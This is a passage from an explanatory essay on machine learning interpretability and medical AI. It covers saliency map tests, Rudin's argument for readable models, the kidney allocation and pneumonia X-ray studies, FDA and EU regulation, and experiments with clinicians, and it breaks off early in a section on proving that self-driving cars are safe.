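Suppose a black box estimates risk from two findings, fast breathing and low blood pressure, and a patient has both. There are four combinations to try. If the patient's actual combination has a weight of 1, each combination with one finding changed has a weight of 1/2, and the combination with both changed has a weight of 1/4, the best-fitting linear model starts at −8% and adds 37 percentage points for each finding present.

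| Fast breathing | Low blood pressure | Black box's risk | Linear model's risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 70% | 66% |
| Yes | No | 20% | 29% |
| No | Yes | 20% | 29% |
| No | No | 10% | −8% |

The explanation includes the right findings and comes close to the black box's output for this patient. But it doesn't show that most of the risk comes from having both findings together. A nurse who relied on it would expect the risk to fall by 37 points if the patient's blood pressure recovered, while the black box's estimate would fall by 50. The explanation also depends on how the four cases are weighted, which has nothing to do with the patient. If all four count equally, each finding adds 30 points instead of 37.

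Critics cited by Garouani and colleagues object that such methods only approximate the model, and that small changes to an input can make their explanations misleading. The methods are also slow, because each explanation takes many runs of the black box. Garouani and colleagues report that fast explanations have been hard to provide, and that many organisations have gone without them.

### Maps that hardly changed when the network did

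For images, a saliency map is often easier to produce. The basic method measures how much a slight change in each pixel would affect the model's score for a label such as "bird". The result is usually speckled, so researchers have developed methods that produce cleaner maps.

In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested several of these methods in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting with the layer nearest the output, and remade the maps after each step. Randomizing the weights erases what the network learned about birds, so a map that showed what the network had learned should change a great deal.

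Maps from the basic method and from a method called Grad-CAM did change. Maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM look sharper, but they barely changed when the researchers randomised the upper layers. In another test, the researchers trained networks on randomly shuffled labels. A network can memorise such labels but can't use them to learn what a digit or an object looks like. Some maps still traced the shape of the handwritten digit in the picture.

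Some of the maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that finds outlines without learning from data. This may explain why they were convincing. Someone who sees the outline of a bird highlighted will probably conclude that the network relied on the bird, even if the outline came from the photograph and the method used to draw the map.

A method that fails these tests is a poor guide to what a network has learned, but one that passes may still be wrong about a particular picture. Editing the picture, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the photographer's tag, gives better evidence.

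### Rudin's case for readable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks researchers should stop explaining black boxes that make high-stakes decisions. In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019), she argued that a post hoc explanation can't be completely faithful. If it matched the black box in every case, it would be a readable model that did the same job, and nobody would need the black box. If it matches in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and the person reading it doesn't know which cases those are.

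This is a good reason not to justify a prison sentence or a refused loan with a post hoc explanation. It is a weaker objection to using one to look for faults in a model, because an engineer can treat a heat map as a hint and then check it with an experiment.

Rudin also claims that the black box is often unnecessary. One example in the 2019 paper is COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to assess whether a defendant will reoffend. COMPAS can draw on more than 130 pieces of information, but a short rule list was about as accurate on data from Florida. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three.

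In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) traces this view to a project that began in 2007 to predict fires and explosions in New York City's manholes. The data included repair tickets typed by dispatchers and records of cables dating from the 1880s. Complex methods did no better than logistic regression. But power engineers could read the logistic regression models, and their comments helped the team correct the data and refine the problem, which made the predictions more accurate.

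Hoadley had told Breiman much the same about credit scoring in 2001. Breiman replied that the credit company's result was an exception, while Rudin considers it the norm. Older work by the statistician David Hand, cited in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020), gives Rudin's view some support. Hand found that simple models often achieved more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones on a popular collection of datasets. The remaining difference can still matter. If guessing the most common outcome is wrong 40% of the time and the best model is wrong 20% of the time, a simple model that achieves 90% of the improvement is wrong 22% of the time, which means 20 more mistakes per 1,000 patients than with the best model.

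### Why many good models make a simple one likely

Rudin also has a theoretical explanation for why readable models so often do well. It starts from Breiman's Rashomon effect, the existence of many different models with almost the same error. Researchers call these models the Rashomon set. If L(f) is the error of model f, L* is the lowest error of any model under consideration and θ is a small tolerance, the set contains every model for which:

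L(f) ≤ L* + θ

The argument has four steps:

1. Many outcomes are noisy. Two patients can have identical records, and one dies while the other survives.
2. Noise makes complex models fit accidents in the training data, so they do worse on new cases. Developers respond by choosing from a simpler class, and a larger share of the models in it seem about equally good.
3. When the Rashomon set is large, it contains whole groups of models that resemble one another.
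4. If simple models can approximate complex ones closely, each of these groups probably includes a simple model. For example, there may be a smooth curve close to a wiggly one.

A short calculation shows why noise makes simplicity cheaper. Suppose a simple model gives a different yes-or-no answer from the best possible model in a share d of cases, and the best model is right in those cases with probability p. The simple model is then right with probability 1 − p, so its extra error is:

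d × (2p − 1)

If a simple model and the best model disagree about 5% of photographs, and the best model is always right about those, the simple model is 5 percentage points less accurate. If they disagree about 5% of patients instead, the gap is only 1 point when the best model is right about 60% of those patients and the simple model is right about the other 40%.

Rudin says the argument does not extend to vision and language. Whether a photograph contains a chair doesn't vary by chance, so there is little noise to make many models equally good, although ImageNet's labels are messier than this example. The condition in the last step is also hard to meet, because nobody has found a short list of rules about pixels that is nearly as accurate as a good image classifier. Rudin accepts that huge neural networks dominate both fields, but argues that they have made little difference to noisy problems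 such as predicting reoffending.

Even for tabular data, the argument makes a simple model likely but doesn't guarantee one or show which simple model to believe. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020) compares three additive models trained on the COMPAS data. They had similar accuracy but "tell very different stories about the dataset", so a judge's idea of what raises a defendant's risk could depend on which training software the developer had used. Breiman raised this objection to statisticians in 2001, and it applies to modern readable models too. Each one shows exactly how it makes predictions, but its curves may not describe how the world works.

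### What interpretability has cost in practice

The most detailed recent measurement comes from kidney transplants. In the US, nearly 30% of the kidneys recovered from deceased donors in 2023 were never transplanted. Coordinators offer each kidney to patients in order of priority, and a kidney that many patients refuse can deteriorate before anyone accepts it. Coordinators can place it faster by offering it out of order, but this is unfair to the patients they skip.

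In *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026) trained models to estimate p, the probability that somebody would accept a kidney within the first 100 offers. They assigned a penalty of 1 to keeping a hard-to-place kidney in the normal order and 0.5 to taking an easy-to-place one out of it. The expected penalty is therefore 1 − p for keeping a kidney in order and 0.5p for taking it out, and the two are equal when p is two thirds.

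They used two readable models, a decision tree and a set of 80 rules selected from a random forest. Each rule comes with a 99% confidence interval. If the interval is 3% to 7%, the rule recommends taking the kidney out of the normal order, because the whole interval is below two thirds. If it is 49% to 71%, the rule makes no recommendation, because the interval includes two thirds. When neither model makes a recommendation, or the two conflict, the kidney goes to a human expert. In the test, XGBoost, a black-box model that combines many trees, took the expert's place.

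The readable models classified 93.5% of the 21,574 test kidneys. Compared with using XGBoost for every kidney, the average cost was 9.1% higher, and accuracy fell from 81.5% to 80.2%. The error rates imply that the readable system left about 215 more hard-to-place kidneys in the normal order and removed about 70 more easy-to-place ones from it.

| Which readable models made a recommendation | Share of kidneys | Extra cost compared with XGBoost |
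|---|---|---|
| Both, and they agreed | 79.4% | 4.8% |
| Only the decision tree | 7.8% | 28.0% |
| Only the forest's rules | 6.4% | 20.0% |
| Neither, or they conflicted | 6.5% | None, because XGBoost decided |

About two thirds of the extra cost came from the 14.2% of kidneys on which only one model made a recommendation. A hospital could therefore use the rules where both models agree and send the other kidneys to experts. This would avoid most of the extra cost but give the experts about three times as many cases.

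The 9.1% could be too low an estimate of what is lost by using an interpretable model, because it includes XGBoost's decisions on the kidneys that the rules couldn't settle, and the rules would probably have done worse on those. It could instead be too high, because the researchers built their tree with CART, a method from 1984 that Rudin criticises for choosing one split at a time without searching for the best whole tree. They also didn't try an additive model.

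Pollack and colleagues acknowledge a more basic problem with the figure. The models learned from past decisions, so a model scores well by predicting which kidneys people used to refuse, even if those refusals were wrong. Because the rules were readable, the team could use an AI agent to compare all 113 with medical research. It suggested keeping 62, referring 43 to doctors and considering the opposite action for eight. Six of the eight concerned donors with acute kidney injury, whose kidneys may do better than the old refusals imply. Doctors still have to check these suggestions, but the problem resembles the one with the asthma rule, and measuring accuracy on past cases wouldn't have exposed it.

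Evidence from larger collections of datasets suggests that interpretable models usually lose little accuracy on tabular data. *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (2025) reviewed 143 papers covering 430 datasets and found that neither kind of model was consistently better. Neural networks tended to do better on datasets that were larger or had more inputs, but their advantage had shrunk over time. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024) compared seven additive models with seven common machine learning models on twenty datasets. After 68,500 runs, they concluded that there was "no strict trade-off". This rules out a universal trade-off like the one DARPA's chart seems to show, but an interpretable model may still be less accurate on a particular dataset.

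Additive models are most likely to be less accurate than black-box models when the outcome depends on many inputs acting together. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that they then need extra terms for these combinations. A doctor can read a heat map of a term with two inputs, but there is no comparable picture for a term with five.

Readable models can also take longer to train. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* tested sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets. A modern additive model did best overall, though most of the methods performed about equally well on yes-or-no predictions, as Rudin would expect for noisy data. The more flexible methods needed 10 to 100 times as much computation as the simplest ones. Software that searches for the best possible small tree took about 100 times as long as ordinary tree software. Its trees were smaller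 but slightly less accurate, so the extra computation made them easier to read but did not fix the weak predictions that Rudin blames on CART. A small tree makes predictions quickly once trained, so a hospital that retrains its model once a year would hardly notice the delay. It matters more to a company that retrains every hour.

That study compared readable models only with one another, and black boxes for tabular data are improving. Tabular foundation models are large neural networks trained on many tables so that they can make predictions on new ones. In one company's benchmark, the newest of these models beat boosted trees and tuned neural networks about 83% of the time, according to mindfulmodeler's *When trees still beat tabular foundation models*. The win rate doesn't show how large the wins were, and many could be too small to matter to a patient. But older comparisons can't establish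 that readable models are as accurate as these new ones.

### What people understand, and what they would choose

All these comparisons rest on the assumption that people understand a readable model better than a black box. Andrew Bell and colleagues tested this in *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022), using models for two public policy problems. Participants predicted a model's output, identified its most important input, and rated their own understanding of the model. People given explanations of a black box did about as well as people given an interpretable model. Extra information about a model sometimes confused participants and lowered their scores.

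This result weakens the assumption that people will understand a model if its form is readable. It doesn't answer the objection to post hoc explanations, because someone can fully understand an explanation that misdescribes the model. A specialist can also still check a short tree line by line, as the Pittsburgh doctors checked the asthma rule, even if an ordinary user learns little from it in a few minutes.

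The public seems to want interpretability but to want accuracy more. Anne-Marie Nussberger and colleagues ran seven studies with 2,475 people for *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Participants considered interpretability more important when the stakes were high or a resource was scarce, as with donated organs. But when they had to trade interpretability against accuracy, they put accuracy first in these same situations.

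That is a reasonable choice if the accuracy figure is reliable. But people who prefer the more accurate model in a survey might choose differently if they knew a model with a good score could still have a fault like the asthma rule.

### Readable to the lender, secret from the applicant

Companies have a commercial reason to avoid readable models, since a rule list is easy to copy. Even if a lender keeps its list private, a competitor can submit made-up applications, collect the decisions and train a model to imitate it. Explanations make this easier, and US lenders must give refused applicants specific reasons.

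Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025), in *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent*, propose a way to give true reasons while revealing as little as possible. Suppose a lender refuses everyone with an income below 5,000. If it tells a 19-year-old applicant this rule, a competitor can learn how it treats everyone with such an income. The lender can instead give the reason as "income below 5,000 and age 20 or under". Everyone who fits that description would be refused. The paper counts this explanation as faithful because it includes every condition of a rule that the applicant meets, even though it adds another condition.

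Their software chooses the extra conditions by searching the facts about the applicant for a small number that together describe as few people as possible. If 800 of the lender's past applicants had incomes below 5,000 and only 30 of those were aged 20 or under, the longer explanation reveals the outcome for 30 people instead of 800. The lender also tells applicants there may be other reasons for the refusal.

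The lender's staff can read the whole model, but it remains a black box to the applicant, and the explanation can mislead even though it is faithful. The 19-year-old might reasonably wait two years and apply again, then be refused again because changing age made no difference to the outcome. Such explanations would also mislead an outsider checking whether the lender discriminates by age, who would need to see the full list of rules.

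## Healthcare since 2018, and what regulators and clinicians ask to see

IDx-DR is a program that examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes. Its maker keeps the source code secret, and most of the program's parts are neural networks that people cannot read. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) still authorised it in April 2018. It was the first AI system that the agency allowed to give a diagnosis without a doctor also interpreting the image. The agency based its decision partly on a clinical trial in ordinary doctors' offices.

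### Separate detectors, tested in ten clinics

Diabetic retinopathy causes more than 24,000 Americans to lose vision each year. Treatment works best early, but fewer than half of people with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as they should. IDx-DR lets staff at a family doctor's office do the check. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, describe how it works:

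1. A member of staff takes four photographs, two of each eye.
2. One algorithm checks the focus, colour, exposure and field of view, and prompts for new photographs if the quality is too low.
3. Separate detectors look for the signs that eye doctors look for, including tiny bulges in the blood vessels, bleeding and fatty deposits.
4. Another trained model combines the detectors' outputs into one result, which is either "more than mild" disease or not.

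Most of the detectors are convolutional networks. The developers trained each one separately to find a different kind of damage, using more than a million small patches of retinal images in total.

The developers of IDx-DR can test its bleeding detector by itself, as well as measure how often the final answer is right. A single network trained on whole photographs, each with only a label such as "disease", would learn whatever patterns predicted the label, and its developers could measure little besides the accuracy of its final answers. IDx-DR has parts that can be inspected, but it is not an interpretable model because most of its detectors are black boxes.

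Abràmoff and colleagues argue that this design lowers the risk of racial bias, because bleeding in the retina is a sign of the disease whatever the patient's race. In the trial, race had no significant effect on accuracy. But only 198 participants had more than mild disease, so the trial could have missed a modest difference. The design also helped to explain why IDx-DR gave more false alarms for people under 65. The cause was probably a shiny membrane in younger retinas that can look like fatty deposits.

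The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites in 2017. The staff who ran IDx-DR had never photographed eyes and received four hours of training. Expert photographers then took more detailed images of the same eyes, and specialists graded those without knowing IDx-DR's results. An outside company locked the software before the trial and held the results, so IDx, which paid for the trial, could not change either.

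Of the 819 people with complete results, 198 had more than mild disease. IDx-DR detected 173 of them and correctly cleared 556 of the other 621. After statistical adjustment, its sensitivity (another name for recall) was 87.2%, and its specificity, the share of people without the condition whom it correctly cleared, was 90.7%. The targets, which the researchers had discussed with the FDA beforehand, were 85% and 82.5%.

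For a clinic, the balance between the two kinds of error matters more than either percentage. To find enough people with the disease, the researchers had recruited some participants because their blood sugar was high. Among the rest, about 19% had more than mild disease. If a clinic tests 1,000 people like this second group, IDx-DR will catch about 169 of the 194 with the disease, miss 25 and refer 75 others unnecessarily. An unnecessary referral leads to an eye examination, where the specialist will notice the mistake, but a missed patient may not have another check for a year. In the study, the system caught 37 of the 38 people whose photographs showed disease advanced enough to threaten their sight.

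A nearly identical version had a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory dataset. The trial's figure was lower partly because novices took the photographs and partly because the specialists had better images to compare them with. A clinic that saw only the laboratory figure would expect to miss 3 of every 100 people with the disease, but the trial suggests it would miss about 13.

The system is now called LumineticsCore, and its maker reports that more than 1,000 clinics use it, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*. The maker also accepts legal liability by contract for the system's diagnoses, which is unusual and gives the company a strong reason to find errors itself.

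### X-ray models that recognised the hospital

A network given a whole image can use anything in it. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They took a neural network pretrained on ImageNet and trained it further on X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH. Its AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from those two sources but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

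Much of the higher score came from telling the two hospitals apart. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays and 1.2% of the NIH's. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without looking at the X-rays, gave an AUC of 0.861. It was this high because about 92% of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the other X-rays came from the NIH.

This trick is useless within a single hospital. When each hospital was scored separately, the network's AUC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH, so it performed about as well in Indiana as at Mount Sinai. The figure of 0.931 was misleading from the start, and scoring the two hospitals separately would have shown this without a test in Indiana.

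Radiology staff place a metal token in the corner of an X-ray to mark left or right, and the tokens vary between hospitals. A second network, trained to identify the hospital, was right about more than 99.9% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH. Cropping out the token would not have solved the problem, because when Zech and colleagues divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

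To test whether such clues did harm, the researchers trained five more networks, each on 10,000 patients per hospital. Overall, 5% of the patients in each training set had pneumonia, and only the split of those cases between the hospitals changed.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC at these two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
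| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly a patient's hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network did at the hospitals it was trained on and the worse it did in Indiana. Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the figures in the last column are imprecise. But all four networks trained on an uneven split did significantly worse in Indiana than at their training hospitals, while the balanced network did not.

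A hospital can't avoid the problem just by training a network on its own patients. Mount Sinai's wards and emergency department used scanners from different manufacturers, and a network could always tell which of the two a portable X-ray came from. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%, against 32.8% in the emergency department), so the scanner was a clue to the diagnosis.

Some shortcuts would pass a test at other hospitals. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, and the tube shows up on later X-rays. A network that learns to detect tubes could do well wherever doctors use them but miss patients who have not yet had treatment. As with the asthma rule, the data already include the effects of good care.

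IDx-DR's design should give it some protection from such shortcuts. A detector trained on small patches cannot use a token in the corner of the image, and it has to tell damaged patches from healthy ones that may come from the same photograph. But patches of a retinal photograph may still carry traces of the camera, just as most regions of an X-ray can carry traces of the hospital. A trial at new clinics is still the best way to find out whether those traces affect its results.

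### How advice software avoids device regulation

In US law, making a model easier to understand can free its developer from FDA oversight altogether. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software is not a medical device if it meets four conditions:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
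2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It is meant to let the professional "independently review the basis for such recommendations" and so not rely primarily on them.

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how a developer can meet the fourth condition. The agency recommends a plain-language account of what the software is for, what information it needs, how the developers built it, what data they used and how well it performed in clinical studies. With each recommendation it makes, the software should point out anything unusual about the patient's data, such as a missing test result.

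A developer could supply most of this for a black box. The FDA lists AI among the methods that a developer might summarise. But it also says doctors will understand a recommendation better if they can see how the software applied its logic to the patient, for instance by matching the patient's results to the criteria in a guideline. This is easy to show for a set of rules but hard for a neural network. The guidance is not binding, and developers may meet the condition another way.

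One of the FDA's examples, which closely resembles MYCIN, is software that recommends a particular antibiotic for a doctor to consider, based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against such software if it meets the other conditions.

The other conditions exclude many programs, however readable the model is. IDx-DR analyses images, so it would be a device even if it ran on three rules. The bedside alarm with its rule printed on a card would also be a device if it took continuous readings from a monitor. It would fail the fourth condition too, because the FDA considers a professional facing an urgent decision unlikely to have time to review the reasons. Urgency also makes people more prone to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestion. The agency therefore treats a program that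 predicts a patient's long-term risk of heart trouble differently from one that predicts trouble in the next 24 hours.

The FDA issued this guidance on 6 January 2026, replacing a version from 2022, and reissued it on 29 January. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the first January version, describes it as less of a change than the agency's talk of cutting regulation suggested. The main differences are:

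- Under the 2022 guidance, software had to offer a list of options. The FDA will now tolerate a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, but it has not defined "clinically appropriate".
- The limit on urgent decisions used to come under the third condition and now comes under the fourth. Its effect is much the same.
- The FDA puts more emphasis on usability. It wants developers to show the most important information first and avoid overloading doctors.

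Covington also notes that the agency does not directly explain how AI products can meet the conditions. Developers of neural networks still have to guess how much explanation is enough.

### What the public learns about a cleared device

Software that counts as a device faces a different test. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that most AI devices reach the market through the 510(k) process. The maker has to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale in its intended use, technology and performance, but not that a doctor can follow the model's reasoning.

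The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026) counted 1,614 devices on the FDA's list in September 2026, up from 1,451 a year earlier. None used generative AI. The FDA has asked for comments on how to regulate devices that do. According to AuntMinnie's *FDA issues discussion paper on GenAI medical devices*, its proposal relies on benchmark tests followed by confirmation in clinical use, so the agency is focusing mainly on evidence of performance for generative AI too.

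The FDA publishes a summary of each decision, but the summaries often leave out the evidence. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, read the summaries for all 691 AI devices on the FDA's list by July 2023.

| Information | Share of summaries that included it |
|---|---|
| Study design | 53.3% |
| Sample size | 46.7% |
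| Sensitivity | 24.0% |
| Specificity | 22.0% |
| Any check for bias between groups | 8.7% |
| AUC | 6.2% |
| Demographics of the people studied | 4.5% |

Some of these gaps may be harmless. A program that measures the volume of an organ has no sensitivity to report, and the FDA may have seen evidence that it did not publish. But a hospital can't use unpublished evidence to choose between two products. Later summaries are only slightly better. According to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, fewer than a fifth of the 168 devices authorised in 2024 had complete figures for sensitivity and specificity, and 15.5% had data on race or ethnicity.

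Evidence that AI devices improve patients' health is rarer still. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) could link only 34 of 1,357 authorised devices to a registered trial. Three of those trials had a main outcome that matters directly to patients, such as survival or serious illness. The researchers may have missed some trials because they found them through links in the FDA's summaries. Their standard is also strict. The IDx-DR trial would not meet it, because it measured correct diagnoses rather than whether fewer patients lost their sight.

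A device can also change after the FDA has reviewed it. Since 2022, US law has let makers submit a plan for future changes, including how they will test them, and then update the device without a new application. About one in six devices authorised in 2024 had such a plan. This gives hospitals more reason to record software versions, because the published accuracy may be for an older version than the one in use.

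Under either US route, doctors may therefore see little FDA-reviewed evidence of how well the software works. The FDA recommends that developers of exempt software tell doctors what data they used and how well the software performed, but it does not require this particular information or check it before the software goes on sale. The maker of a device has to satisfy the FDA, but the public summary may contain almost none of the evidence.

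### Disclosure rules for health records, the EU and the UK

Hospitals also use predictive models built into their electronic health records. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite an evaluation of the Epic Sepsis Model, which more than half of US hospitals had installed. The model missed 67% of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, while raising alerts for 18% of all hospitalized patients. Nurses could not have found the missed cases by reading the alerts more carefully, because the model raised no alerts for those patients.

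Since 2025, developers of federally certified health-record software have had to show users 31 "source attributes" for the predictive models they supply. These include the model's purpose, the uses it is unsuitable for, its training data, its results in outside tests and the developer's plans for keeping it up to date. The rule does not require the model itself to be interpretable. In December 2025 the federal office responsible for the rule proposed removing it as part of a wider deregulation, but the rule stays in force unless the office makes that proposal final.

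Without source attributes, hospitals would depend more on their own tests, and many do not run them. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites figures showing that 70.7% of hospitals with such models had checked them for accuracy and 56.9% for bias.

The European Union's AI Act sets stricter rules for "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives AI in robot-assisted surgery as an example. Article 13 requires developers to design these systems so that users can interpret the output and use it properly, and to supply instructions for use. *Transparency in healthcare AI* (Spagnolli, Tolomini and colleagues, 2026) divides these instructions into 12 sections, including the system's purpose, accuracy, performance for particular groups of people, training data, and how to keep and read its logs.

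One section covers the system's ability to explain its results. The Act qualifies this item with "where applicable", so a developer whose system offers no explanations does not have to add any. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing the system be able to understand its limits, watch for automation bias, and override or stop it.

These duties are not yet in force. They were due to start in August 2027 for AI in products such as medical devices, but an amendment known as the AI Omnibus moved the date to 2 August 2028. It also moved the date for high-risk uses that the Act lists separately, such as sorting emergency patients by urgency, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

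Instructions help only if people can find what they need in them. Spagnolli and colleagues gave the 12 section titles to 812 patients, health professionals, managers and IT workers, and asked where they would look for information such as which types of patient the developers had not tested the device on. The groups had different priorities, and it was not obvious where to look for some of the information.

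A UK national commission published its recommendations on regulating healthcare AI in September 2026. The report, MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), devotes one of its three chapters to trust, transparency and predictability. The two doctors who chaired the commission write in the foreword that AI "has to prove its worth" with evidence of its benefits, safety and later consequences. They also report that the public wanted human oversight and clear accountability. A hospital could meet all of these demands with a black-box model, as long as it tested the model and a named person was responsible for its use.

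Legal scholars have tried to clarify how transparency and interpretability relate. *Challenges and Recommendations in Regulating AI Medical Devices in the European Union* describes a proposal by Kiseleva and colleagues to treat transparency as the legal principle and interpretability as one of several ways to achieve it. American and European rules already work roughly this way, since companies can satisfy both largely with documents.

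### Accuracy, interpretability or validation?

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued that patients are better off with the most accurate model, whether or not anyone can explain it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and they still aren't sure why lithium steadies people's moods. Because less accurate models put patients at risk, London wrote that a blanket preference for simpler models is "simply a lethal prejudice" unless some other benefit makes up for that risk.

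The comparison with drugs is good, but it sets a high standard. Doctors can trust a drug they don't understand because researchers have given it to some patients and not others and counted who got better. Few AI devices have passed a test like that. Aspirin also works much the same in New York and Indiana, while the pneumonia network's best score depended on which hospitals it was tested at. London's argument therefore supports a black box that has done well in trials with patients much more strongly than one that has only a high AUC.

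In *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023) apply London's phrase to the opposite priority, arguing that always putting accuracy first could also be a lethal prejudice. They say that some doctors care more about understanding a system than about its accuracy, and may refuse to use a black box. They add that a more accurate model does not automatically make patients healthier, because the result depends on what doctors do with its advice. They also cite Rudin's argument that interpretable models may not be less accurate.

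An example with invented numbers shows how the second point could work. Suppose doctors alone diagnose 75% of patients correctly. If a black box is right 90% of the time, but doctors follow it for only half of their patients and use their own judgement for the rest, they will diagnose 82.5% correctly. If a readable model is right 87% of the time and doctors follow it for 80% of patients, they will diagnose 84.6% correctly. The less accurate model leads to more correct diagnoses, and the black box would match it only if doctors followed it for 64% of patients.

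The argument holds only if doctors trust readable models more and that trust is deserved. Hatherley and colleagues cite research showing that experts often reject advice from algorithms, especially those that seem opaque. The FDA worries about the opposite mistake, automation bias, in which people rely too much on automated advice. If a model is less accurate than the doctor, anything that makes doctors follow it more often does harm. The argument also doesn't apply to IDx-DR in its usual setting, because no doctor is there to review the image or consider an explanation.

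Marzyeh Ghassemi and two colleagues argued in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2021 that current explanation methods cannot show whether a particular decision is right, and that doctors should look for thorough validation instead. A heat map might highlight part of a lung, but the doctor still has to guess what in that area influenced the model's output.

Hatherley and colleagues share many of these doubts about post hoc explanations. They point out that an explanation describes how a system reached its answer, while a doctor who disagrees needs a justification, meaning a reason to think the answer is correct. They disagree with Ghassemi about the remedy, because they see value in models that are interpretable from the start.

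Ghassemi's remedy also has a weakness. Testing at other hospitals exposed the pneumonia network's inflated score, but it might not expose a model that relies on chest tubes. Reading a model can reveal such a fault, as it did with the asthma rule, but readable models are usually not available for images.

### Experiments with clinicians

In a randomised study published in *JAMA* in December 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations protect doctors from a bad model. They gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute breathing failure, and asked them to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. For some patients, the participants also saw an AI model's estimates, with or without a heat map.

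Some of the estimates came from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. For instance, it gave patients aged 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia whatever their X-rays showed. Its heat maps highlighted areas that had little to do with the diagnosis, such as bone, so an alert reader could notice that something was wrong.

| What participants saw | Change in accuracy from 73.0% without AI |
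|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with heat maps | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 points |

The heat maps recovered only about a fifth of the accuracy lost with the biased model, and even that gain could have been due to chance. The biased model also lowered accuracy far more than the standard model raised it. A hospital guided by this study would put most of its effort into keeping biased models out, because it could not count on staff to spot them.

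Later experiments have found that explanations affect trust more reliably than they affect accuracy. In 2024, Tirtha Chanda and colleagues had more than 100 dermatologists diagnose possible melanomas. AI advice made the dermatologists more accurate. Adding explanations in terms that dermatologists use did not significantly increase their accuracy further, but it made them more confident and more trusting of the system.

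The kind of explanation also affects how doctors use AI advice. Drew Prinster and colleagues (2024) gave 220 doctors chest X-rays with AI advice that was sometimes wrong. Some doctors saw the important area marked on the X-ray, and others saw a similar past case. When the advice was right, doctors who saw the marked area made more correct diagnoses. But they also accepted the advice more quickly, whether it was right or wrong.

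These results support Ghassemi's doubts about explanations as a safeguard. They are weaker evidence against Hatherley and colleagues, because the experiments used explanations of image models. A doctor who can read a whole model might catch more errors. The participants were also judging test cases, so nobody's health depended on their answers.

If its developers had reported accuracy separately for patients over 80, a much simpler kind of transparency, they would have exposed the bias of the model in Jabbour's study before any doctor used it. Lin and colleagues found results by age in only 37 of the 691 public summaries.

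## Autonomous vehicles since 2016, from road miles to safety cases and crash records

The trial of IDx-DR needed only 900 people because diabetic eye damage is common enough for a group that size to include plenty of cases. Developers of self-driving cars most need to know how often their cars will kill someone. Human drivers in the US kill someone only about once every 100 million miles, so a small test fleet could drive for years without a death.

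### How many miles would show that a car is safe?

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, calculated how far a fleet would have to drive. If F is the chance of a death in any one mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − F)ⁿ. Suppose the cars are exactly as dangerous as human drivers. If a run of n miles without a death would then happen only 5% of the time, a fleet that achieves it has shown with 95% confidence that it is no more dangerous than that. Setting (1 − F)ⁿ to 0.05 gives:

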